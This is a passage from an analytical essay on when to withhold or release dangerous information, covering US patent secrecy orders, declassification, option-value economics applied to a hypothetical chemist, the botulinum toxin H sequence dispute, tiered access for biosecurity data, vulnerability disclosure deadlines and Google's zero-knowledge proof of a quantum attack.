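| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 |

Officials lifted 81 orders over the five years, or about 16 a year out of some 6,100. Even at the 2024 pace, they would need more than 160 years to clear the existing orders if they issued no new ones. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, a short web article, reports 102 new orders, 30 rescinded and 6,543 in force for fiscal 2025.

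The low rate of release may be justified, since most of the orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors, and a good warhead design may deserve secrecy for a century. But outsiders have some reason to doubt that officials reconsider every order before renewing it. The list of subjects that can trigger a review is secret. Nestor (2026) reports in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the last public version, from 1971, includes inflatable boats and solar generators. An inventor can ask officials to lift an order, but often does not know what worried them, so the request has little chance of success.

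Officials lifted secrecy much faster when they changed the procedure. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies the roughly 11,200 secrecy orders that the Patent Office imposed during the Second World War. Staff from four agencies reviewed inventions, and a recommendation from any one agency was enough to make an invention secret, but all four had to agree to lift an order, which took two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave the order alone. One agency's records covered 4,837 orders and noted only 311 as rescinded.

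In August 1945 a new patent commissioner, Casper Ooms, called the agencies together, and they agreed that each would have 90 days to list the inventions it wanted to keep secret. All other secrecy orders would end on 30 November. By the end of the year fewer than 800 orders remained, most of them on nuclear energy. The end of the war explains why officials wanted to lift the orders, but the new procedure also made release the default. An invention now became public unless one of the agencies objected, whereas before it had stayed secret unless four agencies acted.

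The US government has a similar rule for its historical records. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *What are NARA considerations when implementing automatic declassification?* (2026), a file of classified records generally loses its classification at the end of the year in which its newest document turns 25, unless reviewers have exempted the file or referred it to another agency with an interest in it. These exceptions created a queue. Around 2011, the National Archives had 400 million pages over 25 years old awaiting processing, and its National Declassification Center had finished less than 5 per cent of them in 18 months, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *An Update from the National Declassification Center*.

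The centre released 92 per cent of the 18 million pages it had reviewed. Those pages had stayed closed mainly because nobody had reviewed them. In fiscal 2016, by contrast, agencies declassified 43 per cent of the pages they reviewed (43.9 million of 102.2 million), according to infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017).

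The centre is still working through old records. The National Archives' *NDC Release Lists* (2026) records 137 entries that the centre finished processing between 29 March and 30 June 2026. An entry can be a whole series of files, so the number is hard to compare with a count of pages. Even after processing, some of the records may need another review under the freedom of information law before anyone can see them.

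A deadline does not help much if the people who must meet it lack the time or the will. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 wanted its records made public. More than two decades later, a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence that presidents had received about al-Qaeda was still classified, as were seventeen interview transcripts. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board blames wider failings in the system and asks for modern equipment and more money. These records stayed classified even though the board, an official body whose job is to press for such releases, kept raising the question.

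### What the holder gives up by waiting

Withholding information therefore also removes an option. If the holder waits a year, whatever other people would have done with the information during that year is lost for good.

Ending the secrecy of the wartime patents recovered only part of what had been lost. Gross searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from patent titles. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the catalogues of 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 they were about as common as terms from other patents, so the products, or at least their names, had caught up. However, inventors filing three or four years afterwards were less likely to cite patents that had been secret for longer. That gap then faded, so the ideas were not permanently forgotten, but Gross describes a "lost generation" of inventions that would have built on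 them. Some companies also moved their research away from the fields in which they had received secrecy orders, and the effect lasted until at least 1960.

Gross found no such drop in citations for companies doing research for the war effort. These companies could ask for permission to show a secret invention to others, especially military suppliers. They also had the government as a customer, which may explain part of the difference. But the result fits the case of the fission papers, where most of the people who could make good use of the physics were inside the project and had read the papers. Withholding information from the public does little harm if the people who would put it to good use already have it. GCHQ, by contrast, had few uses for its discovery, and the people who could have found more were outside.

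The loss is also small when the wait is short and somebody is committed to ending it, as with the bird flu papers, or when the information will be just as useful in ten years. A historian's account of a long-abandoned weapons programme can usually wait, and so can a result whose main value is the credit for finding it, if an editor has kept the manuscript and recorded the date.

The loss from delay is large in an emergency, and when people are making decisions that are hard to reverse. Engineers choosing a standard, for example, need to know about its flaw before they choose. Release can also become more dangerous over time. Lewis and colleagues point out that this happens when information depends on a technique that is about to get much cheaper. A holder who waits for such information to become safe may miss the period when she could have published it at an acceptable risk.

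## What the choice to release later is worth

By keeping her paper in the safe, the chemist gives up the good it could have done in the meantime, but she may find out whether it is dangerous before she has to commit herself. In the 1970s, economists thinking about forests worked out how to value this kind of exchange.

### Wild land

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied activities whose environmental costs nobody can estimate with confidence. In what later became a standard version of their model, a planner decides today whether to turn a tract of wild land into farms. If she leaves it wild, she can decide again in the next period, but if she clears it, she cannot bring the wilderness back. She doesn't yet know what the wild land will be worth later, but she will know by the next period.

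An ordinary cost-benefit calculation replaces each unknown value with its average and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose the land will be worth 10 in the next period if it is farmed. If it is left wild, it will be worth 30 if someone finds a valuable plant there, which has a one in four chance of happening, and nothing otherwise. The wild land's average value is 7.5, so the calculation favours farms. But a planner who waits can keep the land wild if the plant turns up and clear it if not, which gives her 30 a quarter of the time and 10 otherwise, or 15 on average.

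The general result holds for any values. Write W for the later value of the land if it stays wild, F for its later value as farmland, and E for an average over the possibilities:

$$E[\max(W, F)] \ \geq\ \max(E[W],\ E[F])$$

The left side is what the land is worth to someone who sees both values before choosing, and the right side, which is never larger, is what it is worth to someone who chooses first. In the example the difference is 5. It adds only to the value of leaving the land wild, since nothing the planner learns can help her once she has cleared it. She should clear it today only if farming brings in at least 5 more than wilderness in the current period. A planner who ignores what she will learn leaves out the 5 and clears land too readily.

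The value of waiting does not depend on disliking risk. The planner in the example averages her gains and losses, and she still does better by waiting. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion from a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

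Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, applied partly hypothetical figures to a case from Mexico. In the mountains of Jalisco, botanists had found a wild relative of maize that grows back every year without replanting. Breeders might use it to make maize cheaper to grow, but only if its habitat survives. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a one in four chance of any gain, and a gain of $6.82 billion if everything went well. The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion from developing the land and only $0.763 billion from preserving it. The option to choose later was still worth $0.328 billion, so immediate development made sense only if its first-period benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that.

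Withholding a paper rather than publishing it is like leaving a forest standing rather than clearing it. But the forest provides timber, clean water and pleasant walks while the planner decides, whereas a withheld paper does nothing for the public. The public therefore tends to lose more from waiting when the decision is about releasing information than when it is about clearing a forest.

### The chemist's decision in numbers

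Suppose the chemist can publish this year or next year. If the paper is safe, publishing it now brings a benefit B of 100 on her scale of good and harm. If it is dangerous, publishing it causes a loss L of 400. She estimates a probability p of 0.15 that it is dangerous. Waiting a year reduces the benefit by a fraction d, here 0.2, so publishing a safe paper next year brings a benefit of 80. Never publishing has a value of 0.

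Publishing now is worth

$$(1-p)B - pL = 85 - 60 = 25$$

If she had to choose once and for all today, she should publish. She would do so at any chance of danger below 0.2.

Now suppose that a year of further work will tell her for certain whether the paper is dangerous. If it is safe, she publishes it and gets 80. If it is dangerous, she leaves it in the safe and gets nothing. Waiting is then worth

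$$(1-p)(1-d)B = 0.85 \times 80 = 68$$

This is much better than 25, although publishing already looked worthwhile. To see where the gain comes from, suppose she waits a year, learns nothing and publishes anyway. She gets 68 − 60 = 8, which is 17 less than if she had published at once, because the delay loses a fifth of the 85.

Learning raises the value of waiting from 8 to 68. The difference of 60 is the quasi-option value, the gain from being able to use what she learns once she has postponed publication. Here it equals pL, the average harm she avoids by not publishing a dangerous paper. The net option value of waiting is 43, which is the 68 from waiting and learning minus the 25 from the best choice she could make once and for all today.

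The same calculation gives different results at other chances of danger:

| Chance of danger | Publish now | Wait and learn for certain | Quasi-option value | Net option value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 90 | 78.4 | 8 | −11.6 |
| 0.15 | 25 | 68 | 60 | 43 |
| 0.25 | −25 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

At 2 per cent, waiting loses 19.6 in benefit and avoids an average harm of only 8, so the chemist should publish, even though publication is irreversible and she could find out the truth by waiting. At 25 per cent, she can tell without any theory of options that she shouldn't publish today. The option is worth 60 in that case, all of it because she can still publish next year if the paper proves safe. If an official classifies the paper and never reviews it, the whole 60 is lost.

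### Two meanings of option value

People who say that a secret has "option value" could mean either the 60 or the 43. Traeger (2013) worked out how the two are related in *What's the Option?*. The quasi-option value comes from environmental economists, including Arrow, Fisher, Henry and Hanemann. The other measure comes from business investment, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized it in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

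One of their examples is a factory that costs $1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for $200 today, and next year the price will change permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building the factory now is worth $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, even though the owner misses this year's sale. The option to wait is therefore worth $173.

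In the notation of the chemist's case, the Dixit and Pindyck value is

$$\max(25,\ 68) - \max(25,\ 0) = 43$$

The first term is the best she can do if she may wait and learn, and the second is the best she can do if she must publish now or never. The option's value cannot fall below zero because she can decline it. At a 2 per cent chance of danger, it would be zero rather than the −11.6 shown in the table.

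To use the quasi-option value in a decision, the chemist also needs what Traeger calls the simple option value, which is the value of being able to publish later instead of never if she learns nothing in between. For her it is 8. She should publish now only if the value of publishing now exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. Publishing now is worth 25 and the sum is 60 + 8 = 68, so she should not publish now.

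A positive quasi-option value therefore does not prove that waiting is right. Traeger gives the example of a project that costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0, with equal odds. Starting today is worth 1 on average. Suppose that a gain in the next period is worth only 0.6 as much as the same gain today. Then the quasi-option value is 0.3 and the simple option value is 0.6. Waiting is worth the sum of the two, 0.9, so the investor should start today, even though she would learn something valuable by waiting. The economist A. M. Freeman had argued that the quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, showed that he had mistaken it for the net benefit of preserving the land.

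Writers still don't agree on the names. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines the term as the gain from waiting over the better of the two immediate choices. The chemist's quasi-option value would be 43 by that definition. Someone who reads that a secret has a large option value needs to know which of the two numbers the writer calculated, because the holder can use only the net one to decide whether to wait.

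### Imperfect learning and disclosure by others

A year of work may not settle whether the paper is dangerous, and somebody else may publish the same result in the meantime. Let s be the chance that the chemist learns the truth in time, and q the chance that others disclose it first. Waiting keeps a dangerous paper from doing harm only if nobody else discloses it and she finds out that it is dangerous. If the two chances are independent of each other and of the danger, this happens with probability s(1 − q). Otherwise the dangerous result comes out anyway, either from her or from someone else. Waiting is then worth

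$$(1-p)(1-d)B - [1 - s(1-q)]\,pL$$

Subtracting the value of publishing now, (1 − p)B − pL, leaves a simple condition. Waiting wins when

$$s(1-q)\,pL \ >\ d(1-p)B$$

The left side is the average harm that waiting prevents, and the right side is the average benefit lost to the delay. With the chemist's numbers, waiting is better if 60 times s(1 − q) exceeds 17, which requires s(1 − q) to be above about 0.28. If she has an even chance of learning the truth and a 30 per cent chance that others publish first, s(1 − q) is 0.35 and waiting is better by 4. If the chance that others publish first rises to 50 per cent, waiting is worse by 2.

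The condition assumes that a dangerous paper would do as much harm next year as this year. If a vaccine or a software fix will arrive by then, waiting is worth more than the formula implies, and may be right even for someone who will learn nothing. The condition also assumes that disclosure by others has the same effects as a late release by the chemist, a benefit of 80 if the paper is safe and a loss of 400 if it is dangerous. But a rival might publish within weeks, in which case the public loses less of the benefit, or might leave out safety advice that the chemist would have included. Using the formula also requires a figure for p, which someone facing deep uncertainty doesn't have.

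The last assumption is that she publishes next year if she has learned nothing by then. This is the right choice here because an uninformed release next year is still worth 8. If the chance of danger is above one in six, an uninformed late release does more harm than good on average, and she should keep the paper in the safe. The formula then understates the value of waiting because it still assumes that she publishes.

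### Safe information that never comes out

Many institutions would keep the paper secret unless someone proved it safe. Suppose the chemist works for one of these and nobody else will publish. Waiting is then worth 68 if she learns the truth and nothing if she doesn't, or 68s on average. This exceeds 25 only if s is above about 0.37, compared with 0.28 for a chemist who publishes even when she has learned nothing. The more cautious rule makes waiting harder to justify because it gives up the 8 that an uninformed late release would have brought.

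The same figure appears if learning is perfect but follow-through is not. Let the chemist be certain to learn the truth, with no chance of a leak or a rival. The 68 still assumes that a safe paper always comes out next year. If it comes out only with probability r, waiting is worth 68r, and it loses to publishing now when

$$r \ <\ \frac{25}{68} \approx 0.37$$

At r = 0.5, waiting is worth 34, so the net option value falls from 43 to 9 even though the science hasn't changed. An institution that intends to wait may gain more by naming a person who must reopen the file than by paying for a better study of the danger.

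Measuring r for a real institution is hard because outsiders rarely know which of its secrets are safe to release. But suppose that a tenth of the roughly 6,100 inventions under US secrecy orders are safe, and that the 16 or so orders officials lift each year all cover safe ones. Officials would then need about fourteen years to release 37 per cent of the safe inventions, and by then many of them would have lost far more than a fifth of their value.

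### What irreversibility contributes

The left side of the condition is zero if the chemist has no chance of learning anything (s = 0) or if others are certain to publish first (q = 1). In either case, waiting leaves her 17 worse off. Publication is still just as irreversible as before, so irreversibility alone adds nothing to the case for waiting.

Because publication is irreversible, she has to study the danger before publishing if she wants to act on what she learns. Suppose instead that she could withdraw the paper next year and that a dangerous paper did no harm until then. She would publish at once, study the danger, and withdraw the paper if necessary. This plan would be worth 85, compared with 68 for waiting, but it is unavailable because nobody can recall a publication.

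Irreversibility lowers the benefits of acting now, which the decision maker then weighs against the costs in the usual way. Arrow and Fisher expected readers to misunderstand this, so they wrote that an action's being irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken" (quoted in Fisher and Hanemann).

Few researchers have measured how much the option is worth in practice, and the environmental estimates in the OECD chapter vary widely. A survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa asked people, in effect, how much compensation they would want for deciding now instead of a year later, when they would know more. They wanted more than three-quarters of the average amount they would pay for cleaner water, though only 158 people took part. For tropical forests in Costa Rica, Bulte and colleagues found in 2002 that the option justified more conservation but mattered considerably less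 than ordinary questions of value, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world.

The Costa Rican result is a warning for the chemist, who could easily misjudge the damage a paper might do by a factor of two. If she has overestimated the harm and L is really 200, s(1 − q) must exceed 0.57 rather than 0.28. Such a mistake can matter more than whether she counted the option at all.

### When the prospect of learning does not favour caution

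The results about wild land apply most cleanly to all-or-nothing choices. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gives a short proof for someone who must either take a completely irreversible step or keep both choices open. If she would hold back when she expected to learn a little, she would also hold back when she expected to learn more, whatever her attitude to risk. The chemist's choice has this form as long as she can only publish the paper or withhold it.

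Many decisions are about how much to do, and the prospect of learning can lead people to do either more or less. In Epstein's example, a person divides her wealth between spending and saving over three periods, and before the second period she gets some news about the return on her later savings. Expecting more informative news gives her a reason to save more, because money she spends now won't be available when the news arrives. It also gives her a reason to save less, because good information will let her manage whatever she has more profitably, which makes her better off in the future. The net effect depends on her relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how sharply the value of extra money falls as she gets richer. She saves more if it is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1.

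Epstein also gives a general test. Let x be the amount of the act she does today, and let J(x, ξ) be the best average result she can then achieve if her later beliefs are the probabilities ξ. Better information spreads those later beliefs out, since they will more often be close to certainty one way or the other. The test looks at how much a little more x changes J:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}\ \text{concave in}\ \xi \ \Rightarrow\ \text{better information lowers the best } x$$

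If the slope is convex in ξ, better information raises the best x. If the slope is neither convex nor concave, the result depends on exactly what she might learn.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked this out for a substance that may turn out to be toxic. People consume it now and later, and the damage depends on how much has built up. The question is whether society should consume less today because scientists will soon know more. Write v for the value that people get from later consumption, with primes for its successive derivatives. For small risks, or for a risk with only two possible levels of severity, the answer is yes if and only if

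$$-\frac{v'''}{v''} \ \geq\ 2\left(-\frac{v''}{v'}\right)$$

The left side measures prudence, which is how strongly people save when the future is uncertain. The bracket on the right measures risk aversion. Prudence must be at least twice as large as risk aversion. The reason is much the same as for the saver. Better science will help society use the substance well, which makes the future look richer and encourages consumption today. But it also means that people may get very bad news, which encourages them to hold back. Risk aversion determines the strength of the first effect, and prudence determines the strength of the second.

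If relative risk aversion is a constant γ, then at consumption level c, prudence is (γ + 1)/c and risk aversion is γ/c. The condition reduces to γ ≤ 1, the same dividing line as in Epstein's example. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, which don't settle whether the condition holds.

They also calculated an example in which news from scientists could shift the odds of severe damage from 50:50 to either 70:30 or 30:70. With γ at 0.5, the prospect of this news cut early consumption from 10 to 4. When society also could not remove the substance once it had built up, early consumption fell below 2. With γ at 2 and removal possible, the prospect of news raised early consumption. Making removal impossible reduced this effect for some amounts of information and increased it for others.

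Economists disagree about how much these exceptions matter. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the published conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a case that doesn't meet them may still favour flexibility. They accept that Epstein's saver is a real exception, but attribute it to a strong wish for steady consumption from one period to the next, not to risk aversion as such. They also doubt that it matters much in practice. Gollier and Treich later argued the opposite, that the advice to keep more flexibility when uncertainty is greater has "a weak economic basis".

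For secrets, the dispute matters mainly when the holder can disclose by degrees. Suppose the chemist can give her method to any number of laboratories this year and more next year, and the possible harm grows with the total. If benefits and harms both grow in proportion to the total and she simply averages over the possible outcomes, the result about wild land still applies, and the prospect of learning more is a reason to share less now. If she thinks each additional harm is worse than the last, the prospect of learning more might reasonably lead her to share with more laboratories this year, because she expects to stop if the news is bad. She still has a reason for caution, since she cannot take the method back from laboratories that already have it, but it is no longer certain which effect is larger.

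### Irreversible losses on both sides

In the example, the chemist permanently loses only a fifth of the total benefit by waiting. If she would lose more than about 71 per cent of the benefit, she should publish now, even if she were certain to learn the truth and nobody else would publish first.

Climate policy has this problem on a larger scale. Greenhouse gases build up while governments wait, but the OECD chapter notes that money spent on controlling emissions may also be impossible to recover. Gollier and colleagues describe a 1996 study by Kolstad in which a country that invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low can't quickly get rid of the equipment. In that model, expecting to learn more favours less control today. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* notes that governments rarely remove a rule once it is adopted. A rule that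 forbids publication until further notice may therefore be about as hard to reverse as publication.

It can even be hard to tell which act is more flexible. Narain and colleagues discuss a firm that must buy its machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily do the machines' job, buying few machines leaves the firm free to produce a lot or a little. If they can't, the firm needs many machines to have the same freedom. Someone who considered only that the purchase was irreversible would advise buying few machines in both cases.

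An engineer may be in a similar position if she suspects a flaw in a draft standard but fears that describing it would help attackers. Suppose the committee votes in a month and the standard will be almost impossible to change afterwards. A warning after the vote is worth close to nothing, so d is near 1 for any wait longer than a month. With the chemist's other numbers, publishing today is worth 25, and waiting a year is worth almost nothing even if the engineer is certain to learn the truth. Waiting three weeks might still be worthwhile if she can learn enough in that time and the committee can still act on her warning.

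## What waiting teaches, and what only sharing can teach

In the chemist's calculation, waiting was worthwhile because she was likely to learn from a year of work whether the paper was dangerous. This assumes that she can test the danger in her own laboratory while the paper stays in the safe. If only other laboratories can run the test, she can't find out until she shows them the paper.

Fisher and Hanemann drew this distinction in their dispute with Freeman about developing land. Learning is independent when people can get the information without taking the irreversible step, and dependent when only that step produces it. Oil exploration is an example of dependent learning, since a company can't be sure there is enough oil off the California coast until it drills exploratory wells. Learning about the medicinal properties of a forest's plants is independent, since biologists can study them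 while the forest is still standing. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often more relevant to land, because the main doubt is usually about what development would destroy, and researchers can study that before any development begins.

Independent learning still takes effort, and the answer may not justify it. Waiting and learning is worth 43 more to the chemist than publishing today, so she shouldn't wait for a study if the effort it takes counts as a loss of 50 on the same scale. She will learn some things without any effort, such as whether a vaccine has arrived or whether the equipment needed to misuse her method has become cheap.

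Other questions about a secret can't be answered until it is shared with outsiders. GCHQ could have kept public-key cryptography secret for another fifty years without discovering most of the uses that academics found for it. The holder of a secret may also need outsiders to tell her how dangerous it is, because they run the defences that would have to stop its misuse.

### A small release as a test

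If only the irreversible act produces the information, the case for carrying out at least part of that act is stronger. Fisher and Hanemann considered this obvious without algebra. How much to do depends on how quickly the information comes. Freeman had assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything.

Suppose the chemist can learn the truth only by letting other laboratories use her paper. Suppose 5 per cent of its eventual users are enough to reveal it, and that they bring 5 per cent of the benefit or harm. Her other numbers stay the same, including the 15 per cent chance of danger.

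$$\text{No trial:}\quad \max(25,\ 8,\ 0) = 25$$

$$\text{Trial with 5 per cent:}\quad 0.05 \times 25 + 0.95 \times 68 \approx 66$$

Without a trial, she can publish now, which is worth 25, publish next year knowing no more than she does today, which is worth 8, or never publish. With a trial, she takes a small risk today with 5 per cent of users and makes an informed choice about the other 95 per cent next year. This is worth nearly as much as the 68 she would get if she could learn the truth on her own. A trial that needed half of all users would still be worth 46.5.

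Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied the more realistic case in which the chance of learning rises with the amount of development. For example, an oil company that drills deeper is more likely to find out whether there is oil. They define the testing value as what the decision maker gains from the chance to learn by acting, on top of anything she might learn by waiting. In their model, the prospect of learning by waiting always leads to full development or none, but the testing value often leads to partial development.

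Being able to test can therefore make people more cautious. Someone who would have cleared the whole forest may clear a corner of it first. The chemist would publish to everybody today if she couldn't run a trial, but because she can, she keeps the paper from 95 per cent of its users for another year.

Cutting down one hectare of forest leaves the others standing, but a single careless laboratory can release the whole paper. Suppose the chance of danger is 25 per cent, so that without a trial the chemist would never publish. A trial that stays confidential is worth about 56, and one that leaks at once is worth −25, the same as publishing today. She should run the trial unless the chance of a leak is above 69 per cent. But if a dangerous paper would cause a loss of 4,000 instead of 400, she should run it only if that chance is below about 1 per cent. Someone holding information that might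 help to cause a pandemic can safely use only a few testers and has to know them well.

### Botulinum toxin H

Botulinum toxin, made by certain bacteria, is the most poisonous substance known. Doctors treat the poisoning with antitoxins, which contain antibodies that block the toxin. Until 2013 scientists knew of seven types, A to G, and had an antitoxin for each. Then Stephen Arnon's laboratory at the California Department of Public Health reported finding an eighth, type H, in a baby with botulism. None of the existing antitoxins protected mice against it.

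The laboratory described the toxin in two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that October but left out its genetic sequence, for fear that somebody would use it to make the toxin. The journal's deputy editor said the sequence "wouldn't be withheld forever", according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, a report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The plan was to publish it once an antitoxin existed. This looked like a model decision because the laboratory had warned the public, withheld the dangerous detail, and set a condition for releasing it.

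But the laboratory was also withholding the bacteria. NPR (2014), the American radio network, discovered that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had asked for the strain in 2011. In May 2012 Arnon met officials from the CDC, the Defense Department and other agencies, who wanted the strain to test the treatments in the national stockpile. That September an official at the National Institutes of Health wrote to Arnon that he would "simply declare defeat" if the talks went on like this. The officials had not recommended withholding the sequence, though the California department at first told reporters that they had.

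Other researchers had no more success. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to the journal that nobody could properly evaluate the discovery without access to the material. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School, who suspected that the toxin was only a hybrid of known types, repeatedly asked Arnon for the sequence. Rummel said that even a partial sequence would have improved diagnosis, because existing laboratory tests couldn't identify a patient poisoned by the new toxin.

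The CDC finally received the bacteria in January 2014. Its scientists and researchers at the University of Wisconsin found that existing type A antitoxin blocked the toxin in mice and cultured nerve cells. Rummel had been right about the hybrid. The part of it that the immune system recognises is very similar to type A, a CDC official told NPR. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older, unlicensed antitoxin developed by the Defense Department. She guessed that it had been weaker than the one her group used.

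Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence on 11 December 2014, fourteen months after the original papers. They had consulted the CDC and knew of its early results, which did not become public until the CDC's paper came out in June 2015.

The laboratory had therefore promised to release the sequence once an antitoxin existed, when one already did. It was unlikely to discover this by waiting, because it had already run its own test and believed the result. Other laboratories could have corrected the mistake, but only if they had the bacteria. By withholding the bacteria from everyone, the laboratory blocked the finding that would have justified releasing the sequence. The sequence became public within eleven months of the CDC getting the strain.

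Lewis and colleagues conclude from the case that secrecy is sometimes not the safer choice, and that wider disclosure might have done more good than harm. They point out that the worst plausible outcome was a new weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe. But the case supports sharing with qualified laboratories much more strongly than publishing everything. The CDC settled the question with bacteria it received under federal rules for dangerous agents, and nobody had to post the sequence online first.

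Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the biosecurity board that reviewed the bird flu papers, made a similar point in a commentary on the CDC's results. He approved of sending the bacteria only to vetted researchers but thought it could have happened sooner, perhaps before the original papers came out. He also thought the laboratory could have shared the sequence in confidence. Because it didn't, other scientists had to determine the sequence again from the bacteria.

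### Sharing with chosen people

A holder who shares in confidence usually asks the recipients to sign an agreement limiting how they use the material. She can stop adding recipients at any time and can still decide whether to publish, but she can't erase what the recipients have learned. The number of recipients also matters. Fouchier warned that about a thousand experts would need his bird flu data.

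Arnon worried about other kinds of leaks, because anyone could request the sequence under California's public records law and hackers might try to steal it. His team deleted emails that might contain sensitive details and kept the sequence off computer hard drives. These precautions are sensible, but they make it harder to share the sequence with people who should have it.

A holder may also choose the wrong people to share with. Rivals are often the most eager to find a mistake, but the holder has the most to lose by helping them. Keim called it unethical to obstruct competing researchers for personal, professional or commercial reasons when public health is at stake. He suggested giving sensitive data to a third party with no interest in the outcome, or adding a sunset clause that would eventually force the data's release.

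A recent project on DNA screening put several of these ideas into practice. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous. Horvitz (2025), in *When AI Meets Biology*, describes computer studies in which AI tools redesigned dangerous proteins so that this software missed them. Thousands of the redesigned variants slipped through. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleagues began a confidential project on the problem in late 2023 and did not publish it in *Science* until October 2025. By then, a team from several sectors had developed and deployed better screening, according to Microsoft's summary of *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025).

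Other organisations ran the screening, so the researchers could hardly have fixed the problem alone. They told the people who could repair the defences and meanwhile kept the details from everyone else. This took about two years, during which anyone else who noticed the gap could have exploited it.

The published paper omits the most sensitive data. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, holds them and decides who may see them. It sorts the material into tiers, so a researcher who needs only the less dangerous parts does not receive the rest. The arrangement also provides for declassifying material later, which gives somebody a reason to review the restrictions. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose tiers for the AI tools themselves. According to a summary of their proposal,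 *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), access would depend on how risky each tool is.

With tiered access, the custodian can refuse the next applicant, move a file to a stricter tier, or withdraw a tool offered only through hosted access. But an approved user may pass on downloaded files or have them stolen. Someone without permission might also work out a restricted detail by combining the public parts.

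### Deadlines for software flaws

Someone who finds a flaw in software and tells its maker first is sharing a secret for a limited time. Many organisations set a strict deadline, including CERT, to which Bellovin gave his paper on the domain name system, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software and normally allows 90 days. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, say that ordinary software embargoes last only a few months. Finders often wait longer if the flaw is in hardware or an operating system, or if fixing it means changing a technical standard.

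During the embargo, the maker can find out which products have the flaw and whether a fix breaks anything else, which the finder could rarely discover alone. The finder can also extend the deadline at any time before it expires. But someone else may find the flaw in the meantime, and even releasing the fix can reveal it, because attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed.

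The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry. Most of the damage from an unfixed flaw falls on users, so a maker without a deadline may put the work off. If the deadline is too short, attackers learn of the flaw before the fix is ready, and if it is too long, users stay exposed to anyone who already knows about it. The best length therefore depends on how long a competent maker needs and how likely others are to find the flaw first.

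The threat to publish is credible only if the finder will carry it out even when the maker is late. She gives up some freedom to choose later in return for a much better chance that the flaw is fixed and the information comes out. This trade-off usually makes sense for software, which people can repair in weeks. It would be reckless for a pathogen, because pressure cannot guarantee a vaccine by a given date. A deadline can still help there if it forces a decision instead of a release, for example by requiring a committee to meet and justify another year of secrecy.

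### Proving a result without publishing it

Bitcoin and much internet traffic rely on elliptic curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break, though nobody has built one. In 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, found a way to cut the computing resources such an attack would need by about a factor of ten. He planned to publish it, as he had with similar work, because to decide how soon to replace their systems, people need to know what resources an attack would require. This time, some people objected that the design might help attackers more than defenders if such computers arrived within a few years.

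In March 2026 Google published how large a quantum computer the attack would need, but not the attack's design. Babbush and Neven (2026) announced in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. This was about a twentieth of the previous estimate. To support the claim, they released a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

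Babbush and colleagues explain that the secret is a circuit, a list of operations for the computer, which performs the step of the attack that takes the most computation. Google wrote a program that runs a circuit on nine thousand random inputs and checks the answers. The program generates the inputs from the circuit itself, so nobody can choose easy ones. Google then published the program, a digital fingerprint of its circuit, and a proof that the circuit with this fingerprint had passed. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit. The disclosure revealed two general features of the design, but both were common in earlier work.

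Johnson and Rummel had no such way of checking the claim about toxin H. But a proof of this kind is only as reliable as the software behind it. In April the security company Trail of Bits found several bugs in Google's program and used them to forge a valid-looking proof that it had a much better circuit. Its report, *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), describes the forgery and adds that Google has fixed the bugs and that Google's scientific claims are unaffected.

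A proof also verifies only the claim written into its program. Outsiders could use it to confirm that Google's circuit worked, but they couldn't study the circuit and look for improvements. Google could still publish the design at any time, but it could no longer take back the news that an attack with so few resources was possible.

### When the announcement gives too much away

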